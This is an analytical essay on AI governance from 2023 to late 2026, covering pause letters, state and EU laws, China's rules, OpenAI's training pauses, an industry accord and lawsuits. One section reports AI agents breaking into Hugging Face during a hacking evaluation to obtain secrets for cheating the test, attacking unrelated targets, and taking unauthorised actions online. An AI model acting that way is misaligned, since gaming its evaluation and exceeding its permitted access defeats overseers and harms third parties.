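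No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one, after an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. Elon Musk did, but he had set up a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month. Paul Berg's panel had made a similar request to biologists in 1974, but its members were people who would have done the experiments themselves. In spring 2023, the only Western regulator to stop a leading chatbot was Italy's data-protection authority, which used existing law to keep ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks over privacy.

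All three heads did sign the next appeal, a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 and that did not commit its signatories to anything. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) quotes it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Several measures still followed the statement. In July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. In November Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and several countries set up institutes to test models. The statement may have been only partly responsible, because the White House had already summoned the heads of the main laboratories in early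 May, before the statement appeared.

Much of this did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. *Architecture Without an Architect?* reports that Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes, and that the 2025 summit replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" in its name. Many attendees thought the summit was more like a trade show.

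In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. This resembles the proposal to ban mirror bacteria, except that large companies were already trying to build superintelligence. No government has adopted the ban. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, by one of the signatories, suggests a deal with China to cap the gigawatts of new data centres. Such a cap would be crude, but inspectors could check it because data centres, unlike algorithms, are visible.

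### What lawmakers passed and what they dropped

California came close to imposing a real limit in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident.

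New York's RAISE Act also lost its strongest clause, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was in the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 but is not in the final version. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, about what OpenAI earned every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

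Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find out whether a company does what its framework promises, which a reader of the framework cannot. But the audits begin only in 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced today's models several times, and an auditor cannot block a model's release.

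Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill in 2025 included a ten-year ban on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. California's law still took effect a few weeks later, and Illinois passed a stronger one the following year. So far the industry's allies have had more success weakening state bills than abolishing state laws.

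The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Act has prohibited some uses of AI since February 2025, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it can fine a developer that refuses. Developers do not need the Commission's permission before a release, so the Commission can mainly undo releases, and only in Europe. This may be too late for a model with published weights, because other people may already have copies.

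Four of the EU AI Act's eight bans, including the one on scoring citizens, date from a proposal of April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. Lawmakers worked out most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy, which hoped to have successful AI companies of their own, tried to replace these rules with self-regulation. This contrast is consistent with the case for acting early, but it could also reflect the lighter burden of the bans, since few European companies depended on scoring citizens. Limits on weapons are hard to compare because of the same confounding.

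The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by about 16 months, partly because technical standards were not ready. Even without the delay, these rules would not have stopped anyone from training a frontier model.

Since August 2023 China has required companies to register many chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. The main purpose is to control what the chatbots tell people, so warnings about catastrophe did little to bring this requirement about. On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The official theory journal *Qiushi* warned the same month that an intelligence explosion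 could threaten human survival. It is not yet known whether the planned law will restrict development.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found secret information that would help them cheat in the test. They also attacked other targets unrelated to the task. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test. The institute was founded after the alarm about AI in 2023, so the earlier warnings had helped produce some of the new evidence.

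On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own safety framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety.

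According to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, then resumed some of it but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also introduced monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work, a considerable burden for a company already short of computing.

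OpenAI's safety framework, first published in December 2023, is one of the few if-then commitments known to have helped change what a company did. It did not keep Astra off the market for long. Astra had launched by 11 September, 24 days after the announcement (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

By then Sam Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories. In late September OpenAI again stopped training its latest models, The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported. A spokesman said training would not resume until the company had more safeguards.

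Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has paused for safety or for some other reason. 刘 quotes people online who suspected the pause was marketing or a convenient explanation for disappointing training runs. Investors were unhappy with OpenAI's growth at the time, and heavy use of Astra had left it so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. But a company that wants to reassure investors has little reason to announce that its next products will be late. The incident and the threshold are probably the main reasons for the pause, though the shortage may have made the decision easier.

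Neither pause is yet a limit in the sense of a sustained practice. Sales of leaded petrol also resumed after the suspension of 1925.

### Evaluators, an accord and talks with China

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole AI industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a more capable group of agents like those in July could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so, but he did not ask anyone to stop training.

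Amodei's plan had three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and a slower pace, and governments would seek an understanding with China. Anthropic could do only the first on its own. Competing companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, a risk the biologists of 1974 did not face, so Amodei asked the American government for waivers.

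Some of Anthropic's own staff wanted more limits. ABC13 Houston's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reports that a researcher announced his resignation a few days earlier because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly. Joe Benton, who had left a safety team, wrote that colleagues felt trapped because they believed less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

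Outside evaluation, which needed no government action, began quickly. By mid-October Anthropic had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Unlike a published framework, these evaluators can tell the public that something is wrong, but they cannot prevent a release.

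On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence. The companies seem to have been responding to public opinion as well as to danger.

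Talks with China have produced the least so far. After Xi Jinping's visit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The American Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

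A channel for discussing incidents would still be useful if an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, since each government might otherwise suspect the other. It does not restrict what either country builds.

### Asking judges for a limit

Several plaintiffs have asked courts to impose limits on AI that legislators would not. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children and others, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's motion was still pending in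 November.

The broadest case began on 12 November, when four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists self-improving AI and the development of superintelligence among the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful.

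The law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, so the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm these companies threaten to cause (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). No court has ruled on the claims, and a judge may find this a weak basis for halting an industry.

The plaintiffs cite the companies' own warnings as evidence. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Musk said in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation. A warning that produced no limit at the time can therefore become useful in court years later, much as critics of expanding bullets could use the declaration of 1868. If the lawsuit succeeds, executives will have a strong reason not to voice their fears publicly.

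An injunction could stop five companies at once without the consent of any legislature, which nothing else that warnings have produced since 2023 could do. Higher courts would examine it closely for that reason.

### The results by strength

| Type | Measure | Does it stop training or release? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | EU bans on some uses, from 2025 | No, only those uses | For half of them, a proposal made before ChatGPT |
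| Restriction | EU power to have a model withdrawn, enforceable from August 2026 | It could, in Europe | ChatGPT and the alarm of 2023 |
| Restriction | Chinese assessment of chatbots, from 2023 | Yes, for many public services in China | Control of information |
| Developer's pause | OpenAI, August and September 2026 | Some training, for as long as OpenAI chooses | The July incident and Astra's abilities |
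| Audit | Illinois, from 2028 | No | Warnings and more capable models |
| Disclosure | California from 2026, New York from 2027 | No | Warnings |
| Voluntary commitment | Embedded evaluators and the White House accord, autumn 2026 | No | The July incident and public opinion |
| Talks | United States and China, September and November 2026 | No | Rivalry and fear of incidents |
| Undecided | Lawsuits by Florida, eight other states and four nonprofits | They would, if a judge agreed | Visible harm and the companies' own warnings |

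The causes in the last column are judgements, but the dates rule out some alternatives. California and New York wrote their laws before the incidents of 2026, so those laws must have come mainly from warnings. Illinois legislators had also passed their bill before the July incident, since Amodei counted it among Anthropic's successes in June. The pauses and the embedded evaluators came after that incident, and both OpenAI and Amodei named it as a reason. Warnings alone have mostly led to disclosure, while a visible failure made companies change how they work within weeks.

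But the incident had an effect partly because people had prepared for one. OpenAI already had a threshold that Astra might cross, METR knew how to evaluate models, and Britain had a testing institute. Campaigners against blinding lasers were similarly well prepared in 1995.

### Did the alarm of 2023 provoke a backlash?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei argues that some early warnings about AI did harm. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people attracted the most attention. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. The subject became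 polarised, and by 2025 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than in its risks, although the danger was closer than before.

Politics did move in the direction he describes. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, and the international AI summits dropped the word "safety" from their name. The shift also resembles what happened after the swine flu campaign.

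It is much harder to show that the tone of the warnings was responsible. Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order during an election decided mostly by other issues, competition with China gave both parties a reason to favour speed, and the companies had far more money to lose by 2025 than in 2023. Each of these would have weakened the case for limits even if everyone had spoken calmly. California and New York also passed laws in 2025 despite the supposed gridlock. The demand for a pause may even have helped those laws pass by making disclosure look moderate.

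Amodei also stood to gain from the argument, since the extreme measures he criticised would have restricted his company. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei narrows the range of possible actions by attacking people who speak too plainly. Eight months after publishing his essay, Amodei himself predicted that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. If nothing like that is possible by September 2027, his critics could call it a false alarm.

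His better argument against the pause letter is that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of the day could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. But legislators also needed time and could have used the six months, and companies had fewer contracts and customers to defend then.

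### Was the obstacle ignorance or entrenchment?

One of two readings that fit the record since 2023 is that the warnings came when AI companies were already rich and popular, so lawmakers could get little more than disclosure. The release bans in California and New York support this reading, as does the remark in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

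On the other reading, lawmakers chose disclosure because they did not yet know what to restrict. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma and says that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. He gives the example of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where requirements that matter little can easily take up 95 per cent of the effort if the list is fixed. Anthropic therefore supported transparency first. Now that it is clear that models can be dangerous, he wants binding rules like those for aircraft. Outside testers would check large models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government could block a release.

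Demands for limits on AI have grown since the dangers became visible. Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and its co-founder Jack Clark compared AI to a car with no brake pedal (Quartz, 2026). In November, Amodei proposed a law to limit how fast AI can improve itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

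The laws passed so far are not enough to show which reading is right. Between 2023 and 2025 the evidence was thin and the industry was already strong, and either would explain why lawmakers passed only disclosure rules. The coming year should be a better test, because the evidence has improved while the industry has grown even stronger. If governments now adopt binding limits, the main obstacle was ignorance, but if they add only more reporting and audit requirements, it was probably the industry's entrenchment.

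Five months after the July incident is too soon to expect a law, since even the American ban on CFC spray cans took four years. But the measures companies have adopted since July are all ones they can drop at any time, which so far favours the entrenchment reading. Democrats won control of Congress in November and say that AI needs regulation, but Trump can veto any bill they pass. He has encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails.
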